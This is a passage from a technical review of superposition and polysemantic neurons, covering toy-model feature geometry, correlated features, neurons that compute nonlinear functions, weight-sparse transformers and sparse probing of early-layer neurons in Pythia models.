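The first sum rewards the network for storing features, and the second penalises interference. In a linear network, any overlap between two features, positive or negative, adds to the penalty. In this network, the ReLU removes the penalty for negative overlap, and a negative bias removes it for small positive overlap, although the bias also reduces the output for the feature itself.

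### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

When all features are equally important and equally sparse, the number of features stored per dimension depends almost entirely on the sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and found that doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of stored features. Since stored features have squared lengths of about 1, the sum of the squared weights is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing the number of dimensions, $d$, by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per feature. As sparsity rose, this average fell unevenly, staying near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity.

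They also measure the dimensionality of a single feature, which can be written as

$$D_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all features, including feature $i$ itself. A feature in an opposite pair has dimensionality $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. The values for individual features clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a particular shape.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Cosines between its features |
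|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | positive and negative |

The cosines suggest why 1/2 is a common value. In $d$ dimensions, at most $2d$ directions can avoid positive overlap, and $d$ opposite pairs reach this maximum. Packing features more tightly, as in a pentagon, creates some positive overlap, which the network must suppress with negative biases.

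Larger networks combine these shapes. For example, five features in three dimensions split into a triangle in one plane and an opposite pair along the axis perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle then has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2, whereas an even split would give all five 3/5. Features in different groups are exactly orthogonal. The trained toy networks therefore concentrate overlap within small groups, whereas with random directions each feature would overlap slightly with every other. Elhage and colleagues suggest that concentrating the overlap prevents many features from interfering at once.

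*Spectral Superposition* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for these groups. It observes that trained toy models use nearly all of their capacity, meaning that the dimensionalities add up to about $d$. The paper proves that if a model uses all of its capacity, each feature must lie within a single eigenspace of the matrix $WW^\top$. Eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, which keeps the groups apart. Within each eigenspace, the features form a tight frame, meaning that the sum of their squared projections onto a direction is the same for every direction in that subspace. All the shapes in the table have this property.

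The shapes get less regular when features differ. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five features in a plane, each present 5% of the time, and then varied how often one of them occurred. The other four directions moved away from it when it occurred more often and towards it when it occurred less often. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the other four formed two opposite pairs instead of a pentagon, and the network no longer represented the rare feature. Gradient descent often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so these experiments required many training runs. Real features probably differ in both importance and frequency, so exact pentagons are unlikely in a language model.

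### Correlated features and local orthogonality

The features so far have occurred independently, unlike features of text. Elhage and colleagues also built correlated sets, in which the features are either all present or all absent, though their strengths vary independently. In their anticorrelated sets, at most one feature is present at a time.

When the networks stored two pairs of features in a plane, they placed the members of each pair at right angles if the pairs were correlated and opposite each other if they were anticorrelated. The calculation for two features in one dimension explains both results. Placing two features opposite each other causes errors only when both are present. Correlated features always appear together, and anticorrelated features never do.

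A network can be in superposition overall while its correlated features remain orthogonal. In one experiment, six features in two correlated sets of three shared three dimensions. Training often arranged them as an octahedron, with the three features in each set orthogonal to one another and each feature opposite one from the other set. In a larger network with two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, each set also formed its own orthogonal basis. Elhage and colleagues call these "local almost-orthogonal bases".

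"Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that local orthogonality, in which the features of a correlated set are orthogonal to one another, could make PCA valid on a restricted range of inputs. PCA cannot list all the features of a layer in superposition because they outnumber the dimensions. But on inputs where only one correlated set is active, the active features do not outnumber the dimensions, and they are orthogonal, as PCA requires.

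The principal components match the features only if the features are orthogonal and their strengths are uncorrelated across the selected inputs and differ in variance. The toy data do not meet the conditions on strengths. If we select only inputs on which a set of ten features is active, all ten have the same variance, so every orthogonal basis of the space fits equally well. If we add inputs on which no feature is active, the ten features appear and disappear together, and the first component becomes an equal mixture of all of them. In both cases, PCA would find the space spanned by the features but would not reliably find their individual directions. Features of real text probably differ more in variance, which would help. The same conditions apply to the PCA studies of early-layer neurons in GPT-2 XL.

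Correlated features are orthogonal only if the network has enough dimensions. When three correlated pairs were stored in two dimensions, the six features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other, so their directions had a positive dot product. If the network has room for only one of two correlated features $a$ and $b$, it stores their first principal component, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and discards the difference.

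The solution for the three pairs ranged from superposition to PCA, depending on how often the pairs were present. When each pair was present at most 5% of the time, all six features formed a hexagon. As the pairs became more common, they collapsed one after another, each into a single direction. All three had collapsed by the time $p$ was between 0.25 and 0.5, and beyond that the solution was equivalent to PCA. Sparsity therefore makes superposition more likely, while correlation makes a PCA-like solution more likely, and data with both properties can produce a mixture.

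### When overlap helps

In the experiments with independent features, overlap only makes reconstruction worse. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) that this account is incomplete for real text, because correlated features can overlap in ways that improve reconstruction.

The simplest example has two features that always have the same strength. Suppose a network represents both with the same vector of length $1/\sqrt{2}$. Each feature then contributes half its strength to its own reading and half to the other's. Because the strengths are equal, each reading is exactly right, even though half of it is interference from the other feature. More generally, if the data vary in no more than $d$ directions, PCA reconstructs them perfectly, and the interference in each reading is proportional to the feature's own strength.

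To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues kept the storage model's decoder but replaced the artificial data with text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing very common ones such as prepositions. They merged every 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into one sample and treated each word as a feature, with value 1 if it appeared in the sample and 0 if it didn't. This gave about 1.6 million training samples with known features and natural correlations between them.

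The months of the year show the effect most clearly. Neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones, so PCA on the data columns for the 12 months arranges them in a circle. Prieto and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden dimensions and found the same circle in the learned directions. No two of these directions were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.98.

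In an ideal version with 12 evenly spaced month features in two dimensions, PCA would give each direction a squared length of 1/6. January would therefore contribute 1/6 to its own reading. December and February would each add 0.14, while July would subtract 1/6. If all 12 months were present, their contributions would cancel. Prieto and colleagues found something similar for "Christmas" in the trained network. December increased its reading, but the contributions of all the months together nearly cancelled, so a text that simply lists the months doesn't produce a false reading.

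Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, but they use "superposition" more loosely than Elhage and colleagues do. For Prieto and colleagues, the features' directions must overlap and a decoder must be able to read them, but there need not be more features than dimensions. The twelve months fit only this looser definition, since 1,000 dimensions could easily hold twelve orthogonal directions. The network as a whole fits both definitions because it represents 10,000 words in those 1,000 dimensions.

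The ReLU remained important for other words. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, $R^2$ was above 0.5 on held-out text but close to zero when each word occurred alone. In 81% of the held-out samples containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept its output at zero. The network thus used helpful overlap and filtered out harmful overlap for the same feature. As a result, it largely misses "Beatles" in unusual contexts.

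Prieto and colleagues counted how many words needed the nonlinearity in a network with 800 dimensions. At a threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 required a nonlinear decoder. The remaining 5,400 or so presumably fell below the threshold with either decoder. Among the words that the network stored reasonably well, about eight times as many therefore depend on filtering as are in linear superposition.

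The number of dimensions again affected the geometry. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports, names and sciences. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but clear clusters returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. This penalty favours PCA-like solutions because their squared lengths add up to only $d$, the number of dimensions, while solutions that filter interference need a squared length of about 1 for every stored feature. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly orthogonal while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern, probably because the numerals are rarer.

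A test with 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle showed the same dependence. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network found the circle that PCA finds. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with 12 it made all the features orthogonal to one another.

These results contradict the earlier ones less than they appear to. The side-by-side features and collapsed pairs that Elhage and colleagues found are also cases in which correlated features share directions because the model has too few dimensions. Real text adds larger groups of correlated words that vary along only a few main directions, which makes sharing more useful. Whether related features form a local orthogonal basis therefore depends on the available capacity, and researchers who use PCA on related tokens cannot assume that they do. In a group like the months, the leading components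 would describe the time of year, with no component for any individual month.

A network may be unable to read features even when they form sensible clusters. Words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 still clustered by meaning because the network had placed them near related words without storing most of what distinguished them.

A circle can also arise without superposition or correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to give the relative positions of US cities, both with uncorrelated inputs. The addition network represented sines and cosines of the numbers, which form circles, and the city network represented the cities' coordinates, which form a map. The city network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions carrying the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed just those directions. The map arose because the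 network needed the coordinates for its calculations.

### How far the results apply to transformers

How the small-model results apply to early layers depends on which features occur together at one token position. A sample in the bag-of-words data covers 20 lines or paragraphs, so it often contains both "December" and "Christmas". The vector entering layer 0 of GPT-2 XL represents only one token and its position, so features for the identities of two different tokens never occur together there. The results for anticorrelated features match that case more closely. Broader properties of a token, such as being a noun and being plural, do occur together, and attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, but they trained it to output all the words seen so far, which is a bag-of-words task too.

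The storage model can't show whether features align with neurons. Its ReLU acts on the output rather than the hidden numbers, so the hidden layer, like the residual stream, has no privileged axes. For example, a network might store four features in a plane as two opposite pairs along the hidden axes, so that each hidden number responds to two features. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees makes each hidden number respond to all four, but doesn't change $W^\top W$ or any output. The experiments are therefore relevant to superposition in the token embeddings and the residual stream, but testing the alignment claim in a toy model requires a nonlinear hidden layer.

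Researchers cannot simply repeat the toy-network measurements of superposition on a language model. As Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculating the average number of dimensions per feature requires knowing the features and their directions. The result also changes if all the weights are multiplied by a constant. The importance and sparsity of features, which determine how the toy networks behave, are also unknown for real features. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to generalise but are much less sure about the geometry. They write of their results as a whole that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

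## Small models whose neurons compute, and models trained to keep neurons separate

To test the alignment claim, Elhage and colleagues gave the storage model's hidden layer a ReLU of its own:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each hidden number is now a neuron, and rotating the hidden layer would change the outputs. Row $k$ of $W$ holds the weights from the features to neuron $k$. If one entry in the row is large and the rest are near zero, the neuron is monosemantic.

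### When features get their own neurons

Elhage and colleagues gave this network five neurons and trained it on 10 features, each 0.75 times as important as the one before. Such small networks are hard to optimise, so they trained 1,000 at each sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| Probability that a feature is present | Features with their own neuron | Features that share neurons |
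|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 in two neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 in three neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 in four neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | none | 8 in five neurons |
| 0.04 or less | none | 10 in five neurons |

When features are common, the alignment claim holds exactly, though the network drops the five least important features. As features become rarer, the network stores more of them and fewer neurons remain monosemantic. In the second row, only the three most important features keep their own neurons.

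Features share neurons in a regular pattern. In the second row, the three sharing features have weights proportional to (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on their two neurons. The first direction is orthogonal to the other two, which are opposite each other. After the ReLU, however, the features produce the activation patterns (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first feature's activations overlap with those of the other two even though its weights are orthogonal to theirs. In the last row, each feature activates a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so if every feature has a different pair, each neuron responds to four features.

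The axes still matter here, because each feature uses a small set of neurons instead of an arbitrary direction. But the task doesn't need a hidden ReLU, since copying an input is linear. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes the biases all positive and the neurons behave linearly, as in the rotated layer described earlier. Without biases, a network with enough features reproduces their effect by averaging over many features. The results in the table come from a network with no biases and too few features to do this.

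### Computing absolute values

A task that needs the nonlinearity avoids this weakness. Elhage and colleagues let the features take values between −1 and 1 and trained the network to output the absolute value of each, with separate input and output weights. Two ReLU neurons can compute one absolute value exactly:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

In the network trained with three features and six neurons, each feature had one neuron for its positive values and another for its negative values. The two neurons in each pair had exactly opposite read vectors, so they were not orthogonal and the weight claim failed for them, even though each neuron responded to only one feature.

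The main experiment had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough to compute the absolute values of 20 features exactly. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before, so the 21st was about 1% as important as the first. When features were present at least 30% of the time, every neuron was monosemantic. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic and handled the less important features. More neurons became highly polysemantic as features became rarer, and at 0.1% all 40 were.

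In between, many neurons had one large weight and several small ones. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on feature A and 0.2 on feature B. At full strength, B activates the neuron only a fifth as much as A. Someone who looks only at the inputs that activate the neuron most will see A every time and call the neuron monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues point out that earlier work on language models had found many neurons whose strongest activations had one clear meaning and whose weaker ones had others.

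They also worked out how the network limits errors from some of the shared neurons. In their example, a neuron reads feature $a$ with weight 2 and feature $b$ with weight −1/2, and writes to the two outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is absent, the activation is 2, so the output for $a$ is correctly 1 but the output for $b$ is 4. If $b$ is −1 and $a$ is absent, the activation is 1/2, so the output for $b$ is correctly 1 and the output for $a$ is only 0.25. Nearly all the interference is therefore in the output for $b$. A second neuron strongly suppresses that output when $a$ is positive, and the output ReLU turns the resulting negative value into zero. This means the network can miss $b$ when both features are present, but sparse features seldom occur together.

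The experiment shows that gradient descent can produce polysemantic neurons that perform useful nonlinear computations. It doesn't measure how much the network gains by sharing neurons among features. Elhage and colleagues say they cannot compare losses across sparsities because changing the sparsity changes the task. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies networks that compute logical ANDs, also objects that the 2022 toy models focus on representation and perform largely trivial computations.

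### Sharing by accident

In these experiments, features shared neurons only in networks with more features than neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity and attribute it to the random initial weights.

Their toy network resembles the storage model, but it has at least as many hidden units $m$ as features $n$. Each input contains only one feature, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights encourages sparse activations. This penalty, rather than a hidden nonlinearity, is what makes the axes special. If we ignore interference and constant factors, the weight $W_{ki}$ between feature $i$ and unit $k$ changes during training at the rate

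$$(1-\|W_i\|^2)\,W_{ki} \;-\; \lambda\,\text{sign}(W_{ki})$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the second shrinks every weight by the same amount. Weights larger than $\lambda/(1-\|W_i\|^2)$ therefore grow and smaller ones shrink. As the feature's direction approaches length 1, this threshold rises and eliminates more weights until only one is left. The unit that happened to start with the largest weight usually wins the feature.

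Two features have the same winner with probability $1/m$. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere and training separates them. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU on the output removes the interference, so both features stay. Half of the collisions are of this second kind, and there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, so we should expect about

$$\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

shared units. For 256 features, that is 64 shared units out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. Networks trained across this range of widths roughly matched the prediction. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 units, 64 times as many as there are features. Shi and colleagues add that noise can preserve such accidents too, not just a penalty.

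The account depends heavily on features never occurring together. An opposite pair causes errors only when both features appear in the same input, so if that never happens, there is no error for training to reduce by breaking up the pair. The pair might not survive if the features sometimes appeared together. Unrelated features of text probably do co-occur rarely, so the assumption is less artificial than it looks, but how rarely they must co-occur for such pairs to survive is an empirical question.

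This exact mechanism is also hard to carry over to a transformer's MLP neurons, because one of the two features must make the shared unit negative, and a ReLU neuron can't go below zero (GELU allows only slightly negative values). By this formula, a layer with 6,400 neurons and 1,000 features would have only about 39 shared neurons. Each could hold at most two features, one of each sign. Accidents of this kind could explain some polysemantic neurons in a wide layer, but not neurons that each respond to a dozen unrelated things. Other accidents of training might explain those, as the absolute-value and AND experiments on LessWrong suggested.

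### Neurons that specialise

Random starting weights can also lead to separate neurons. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on clustered data. A different property of the input matters in each cluster, and the networks receive no cluster labels.

In the first task, each input has 60 coordinates and belongs to one of 25 clusters. The first 25 coordinates identify the cluster. In cluster $c$, coordinate $c$ is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0. The next 25 coordinates vary widely in every cluster, but the correct answer for cluster $c$ depends only on coordinate $25 + c$, through a function such as a sine or a cubic. The last ten are irrelevant. To answer correctly, the network must identify the cluster and apply that cluster's function to the right coordinate.

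A neuron that works for only one cluster should read only that cluster's two coordinates. Abedsoltan and colleagues measure this with a specialisation score. If $u_j$ is the neuron's read vector scaled to length 1, $\mu_c$ the direction that identifies the cluster and $v_c$ the direction that determines the answer, the score is

$$S_j = \max_c \sqrt{(u_j\cdot\mu_c)^2+(u_j\cdot v_c)^2}$$

They call a neuron specialised if its score is at least 0.9, meaning at least 81% of its squared weight lies in the plane of a single cluster. As a baseline, they randomised the directions of each neuron's weights separately within the coordinates that identify the cluster and within those that determine the answer, keeping the total weight in each block the same. Almost no randomised neurons reached 0.9.

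A second score measures how selectively the neuron fires on its own cluster. It divides the neuron's mean squared activation on that cluster by the sum of its mean squared activations on all 25 clusters, so a neuron that fired equally on all of them would score 0.04. The last column below gives the share of specialised neurons that score above one half. All percentages cover only active neurons, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of total importance to the output.

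| Task | Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised | Of these, firing mainly on their own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 clusters, orthogonal directions | ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| | GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| | ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| | SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% |
| 50 clusters, non-orthogonal directions | ReLU | 3,332 | 22% | 99.5% |
| | GELU | 502 | 75% | 65% |
| | ReGLU | 399 | 75% | 99% |
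| | SwiGLU | 692 | 40% | 69% |

ReGLU and SwiGLU, gated units common in newer transformers, multiply two weighted sums together. For these units, Abedsoltan and colleagues require both sets of weights to point into the same cluster's plane.

The important directions in the first task are the input coordinates themselves, an artificial convenience that the second task removes. The second task has 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, 20 for identifying the cluster and 20 for determining the answer, so neither set of 50 directions can be fully orthogonal. The neurons still specialised, but their read vectors must overlap wherever the clusters' directions do. This is another case in which neurons can specialise in separate features while the weight claim fails.

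A neuron can read the right directions and still not be monosemantic. With GELU, which GPT-2 XL also uses, only about 36% of the active neurons in the first task were specialised and also fired mainly on their own cluster. A likely reason is that the coordinate that determines the answer in cluster 7 varies just as much in cluster 12, so a neuron that reads it will also fire on inputs from cluster 12 unless the cluster-identifying coordinate and the bias prevent it.

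Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that specialisation must occur in a simplified version of the first task. If the weights start small enough, every neuron's read vector will lie almost entirely within one cluster's plane at some point early in training. Directions that mix clusters are unstable, so a small disturbance pushes the neuron towards a single cluster, and its random starting direction determines which one. In the network of Lecomte and colleagues, by contrast, the starting weights can lock two colliding features onto one unit. The theorem covers only the weights early in training and does not establish how selectively the neurons fire.

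Specialisation also helps the network learn. A method that looks for one set of important directions for the whole dataset did about as well as the neural networks when there were one or two clusters, but did worse when there were many. In a related idealised setting, Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that the number of examples a neural network needs grows only polynomially with the number of clusters, while the number the other method needs grows faster than any polynomial.

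These results make the alignment claim more plausible for data that divide into separate situations, provided the network has plenty of neurons. The network in the first task has 4,096 neurons for 25 clusters, more than 160 per cluster, so it doesn't need to share neurons between clusters. Each input also belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas a token in a text can be a noun, plural, French and part of a quotation at once. Yet 84% of the active ReLU neurons in the first task fell short of the threshold, which a shortage of neurons is unlikely to explain.

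### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

To show computation in superposition, a network must compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and do so better than a network that doesn't share neurons between functions. The "compressed computation" model, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, seemed to meet this standard. It had 50 ReLU neurons and had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1.

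If each neuron could serve only one input, the network's 50 neurons could handle 50 of the 100 inputs and would have to ignore the rest. An input that is present is positive half the time, and the mean square of a positive input is 1/3, so ignoring an input that is present adds 1/6 to the loss on average. Since half of the inputs are ignored, the loss per active input would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network achieved about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it appeared to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

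*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the advantage to an unintended part of the task. In the original model, the inputs enter a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along random, nearly orthogonal directions, and the outputs come from the same directions. The correct output for input $x_i$ is $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. The stream is supposed to carry $x_i$ past the neurons unchanged, leaving them to add the ReLU. But random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.03, so each output also picks up a little of every other input. The neurons have to correct this as well, and their real target is

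$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \sum_j M_{ij}\,x_j$$

where the mixing matrix $M$ contains the corrections. One might expect the extra job to make the task harder. Instead, the network's advantage grew with the size of $M$ and vanished when the researchers set $M$ to zero. A network that had learned with the mixing term also lost its advantage as soon as training switched to clean labels, so the term wasn't just helping gradient descent find a good solution.

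A plausible reason is that the ReLU has a linear part, since $\text{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$. The mixing matrix $M$ strengthens the linear part of the target along some directions and weakens it along others. Fifty neurons can then reproduce the strong directions and leave out the weak ones, which reduces the loss without computing 100 separate ReLUs. The trained weights fit this explanation, since the neurons' directions lay mostly in the space spanned by the eigenvectors of $M$ with the 50 largest eigenvalues. A solution built from $M$ alone also beat the earlier baselines, although it didn't fully match the trained network.

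The lower loss was the main evidence that sharing neurons between functions helped the model, so without it the model no longer demonstrates computation in superposition. When trained on clean labels with a squared-error loss, the network learns only half of the functions. This criticism does not apply to the absolute-value experiment, which has no mixing term, but it does show why weights spread over many features are weak evidence on their own. Demonstrating computation in superposition also requires comparing the model with the best solution that doesn't share neurons, on exactly the same task.

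The outcome also depends on how heavily the loss penalises large errors. Suppose a network can make either an error of $e$ on one function and none on another, or an error of $e/\sqrt{2}$ on both. The total squared error is $e^2$ in both cases, but the sum of the fourth powers falls from $e^4$ to $e^4/2$ when the error is spread, so a fourth-power loss rewards spreading it. A later version of the experiment used this loss and removed the residual connection. The network then learned all 100 functions about equally well. Each input strongly activated between five and seven of the 50 neurons, so the average neuron responded strongly to 10 to 14 inputs. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but changing the loss function was enough to switch between this and one function per neuron. Language models use neither loss, because they are trained to predict probabilities for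 the next token.

### Language models trained to keep features apart

Researchers can also ask what happens when they push a language model towards alignment. In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition by penalising the absolute size of the hidden activations, at the cost of a higher loss. (Lecomte and colleagues use much the same penalty, and in their network it contributes to accidental sharing, so it isn't a reliable cure for every kind of polysemantic neuron.)

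An early attempt on real transformers, also from 2022, changed the activation function. A softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's sum by its softmax, a share that depends on the sums of all the neurons in the layer:

$$a_i = z_i \cdot \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This makes the neurons compete, which shrinks a feature spread across several neurons much more than a feature with its own neuron. Suppose a feature in a layer of four neurons produces the sums (4, 0, 0, 0). The first neuron's activation is then about 3.8. If the feature is instead spread evenly as (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, each activation is only 0.5 and the vector's length drops from 4 to 1.

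But competition does not make a neuron monosemantic at every activation strength. Elhage and colleagues cited this work when describing language-model neurons whose meaning is clear only at their strongest activations.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) constrained the weights instead. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so the model cannot easily spread a feature over many of them. This constraint gives even the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would make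 the mostly zero weight matrices dense, which the training rule forbids.

To test whether the constraint had separated the model's computations, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still perform it with everything else fixed at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its parts. At the same loss on ordinary code, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models, whose weights are unrestricted. Deleting only the circuit from a sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the model depended on that circuit.

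The circuit for closing strings begins in the MLP block of layer 0, where two neurons produce a "quote detector", which is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and a "quote type classifier", which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the string must close. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

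Whether each of these two signals matches a single feature depends on how we define the features. Each feature has its own signal if the features are "this is a quotation mark" and "which kind it is". But if we choose "double mark" and "single mark" instead, both signals respond to both features, whose directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), as in the rotated layer from the start. The first description is more natural because the attention head uses the two signals for different purposes. So to judge whether an early neuron is aligned with a feature, we may need to look at how later layers use it as well as which tokens activate it.

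Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A very long list should dilute this average, and the full model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they may use a similar method.

The separation was incomplete. When Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's nodes across the full range of training text, only some were exactly monosemantic. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread across several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition within small groups of nodes may be fundamentally useful, or that their models were too narrow.

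Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gave simpler circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not yet keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Part of this extra compute surely has causes other than giving up superposition, so it is an unreliable measure of how much ordinary models rely on superposition. Current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights badly, and the training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive. The restriction also removes connections that a model with perfectly monosemantic neurons might still use. Elhage and colleagues expected that giving up superposition would greatly hurt a model with a fixed number of neurons, but they noted that the real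 constraint is computation rather than the number of neurons. Other architectures might therefore separate features with less compute.

The 16-fold difference in circuit size shows that weight sparsity makes a model easier to decompose along its coordinate axes, but it doesn't measure how many of a dense model's neurons are polysemantic. Gao and colleagues count connections to individual coordinates of the residual stream. Those coordinates are arbitrary in a dense model, so rotating them would change the count but not the model's outputs. Even a dense model whose MLP neurons were all monosemantic could still have large circuits by this measure, because every neuron reads from every coordinate.

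To connect the two kinds of model more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their residual streams at each layer. They changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make a line of code end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore seems to represent the quotation-mark feature along some direction in its residual stream, but the bridges don't show whether any single neuron represents that feature on its own.

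## What early-layer neurons respond to in trained language models

Gao and colleagues trained their models under a special constraint to separate features. In the most detailed study of early neurons in ordinary language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues searched for features neuron by neuron. Most of the related work is about as old. Two studies from 2025 add to it, but both tested GPT-2 again rather than newer models.

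### Searching for a feature's neurons

Gurnee and colleagues used seven Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. The models range from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. For each of more than 100 features, such as "this token is a verb" or "this text is in French", the researchers labelled examples and looked for the neurons that best predicted the label.

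Their tool was the k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use at most $k$ neurons from a layer. It predicts that the feature is present when

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i a_i + c > 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $S$ is the chosen set of neurons, and training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $c$. Choosing $S$ is the hard part. A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, which gives about 92 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues found a simple shortcut that works nearly as well as an exact search. It ranks the neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the feature, and keeps the top $k$.

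Each probe's F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged examples that have the feature) and recall (the share of examples with the feature that the probe flags). Averaged over models and features, the best single neuron in the best layer scored about 0.83 and the best eight scored about 0.9. One neuron picked at random scored 0.57 and eight scored 0.76, so a good score for a large set of neurons is not very informative.

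A high score at $k = 1$ shows that one neuron tracks the feature within the test data, but the neuron may also respond to things the data don't include. A feature that needs several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. Each neuron would be monosemantic, yet a probe for the combined feature would need all three.

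### Word pairs that share neurons

Gurnee and colleagues suspected that superposition would be easiest to find in phrases, so they chose 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "high school". For each phrase they collected 2,000 short snippets that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with a different word followed by its second word. The probe used only the activations at the last token. A neuron that responded to "security" after any word would not distinguish "social security", because it would also fire on "national security".

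For every phrase, many individual neurons separated the snippets almost perfectly. On a much larger and more varied body of text, however, the same neurons also fired on many different unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

But a few such neurons together could do what none could do alone. In one layer of Pythia 1B, the researchers found three neurons that each responded to "social security" and mostly ignored pairs containing only one of the two words. Each neuron also fired on many other phrases, some of which excited it more strongly than "social security" did. When the researchers added the three activations together, the totals for "social security" were almost completely separate from those for every other combination in the text. They give examples for all 21 phrases from layers 1 to 3 of the model.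 (Layer 0 cannot detect word pairs in Pythia, because its MLP block runs in parallel with its attention heads and sees only the current token.)

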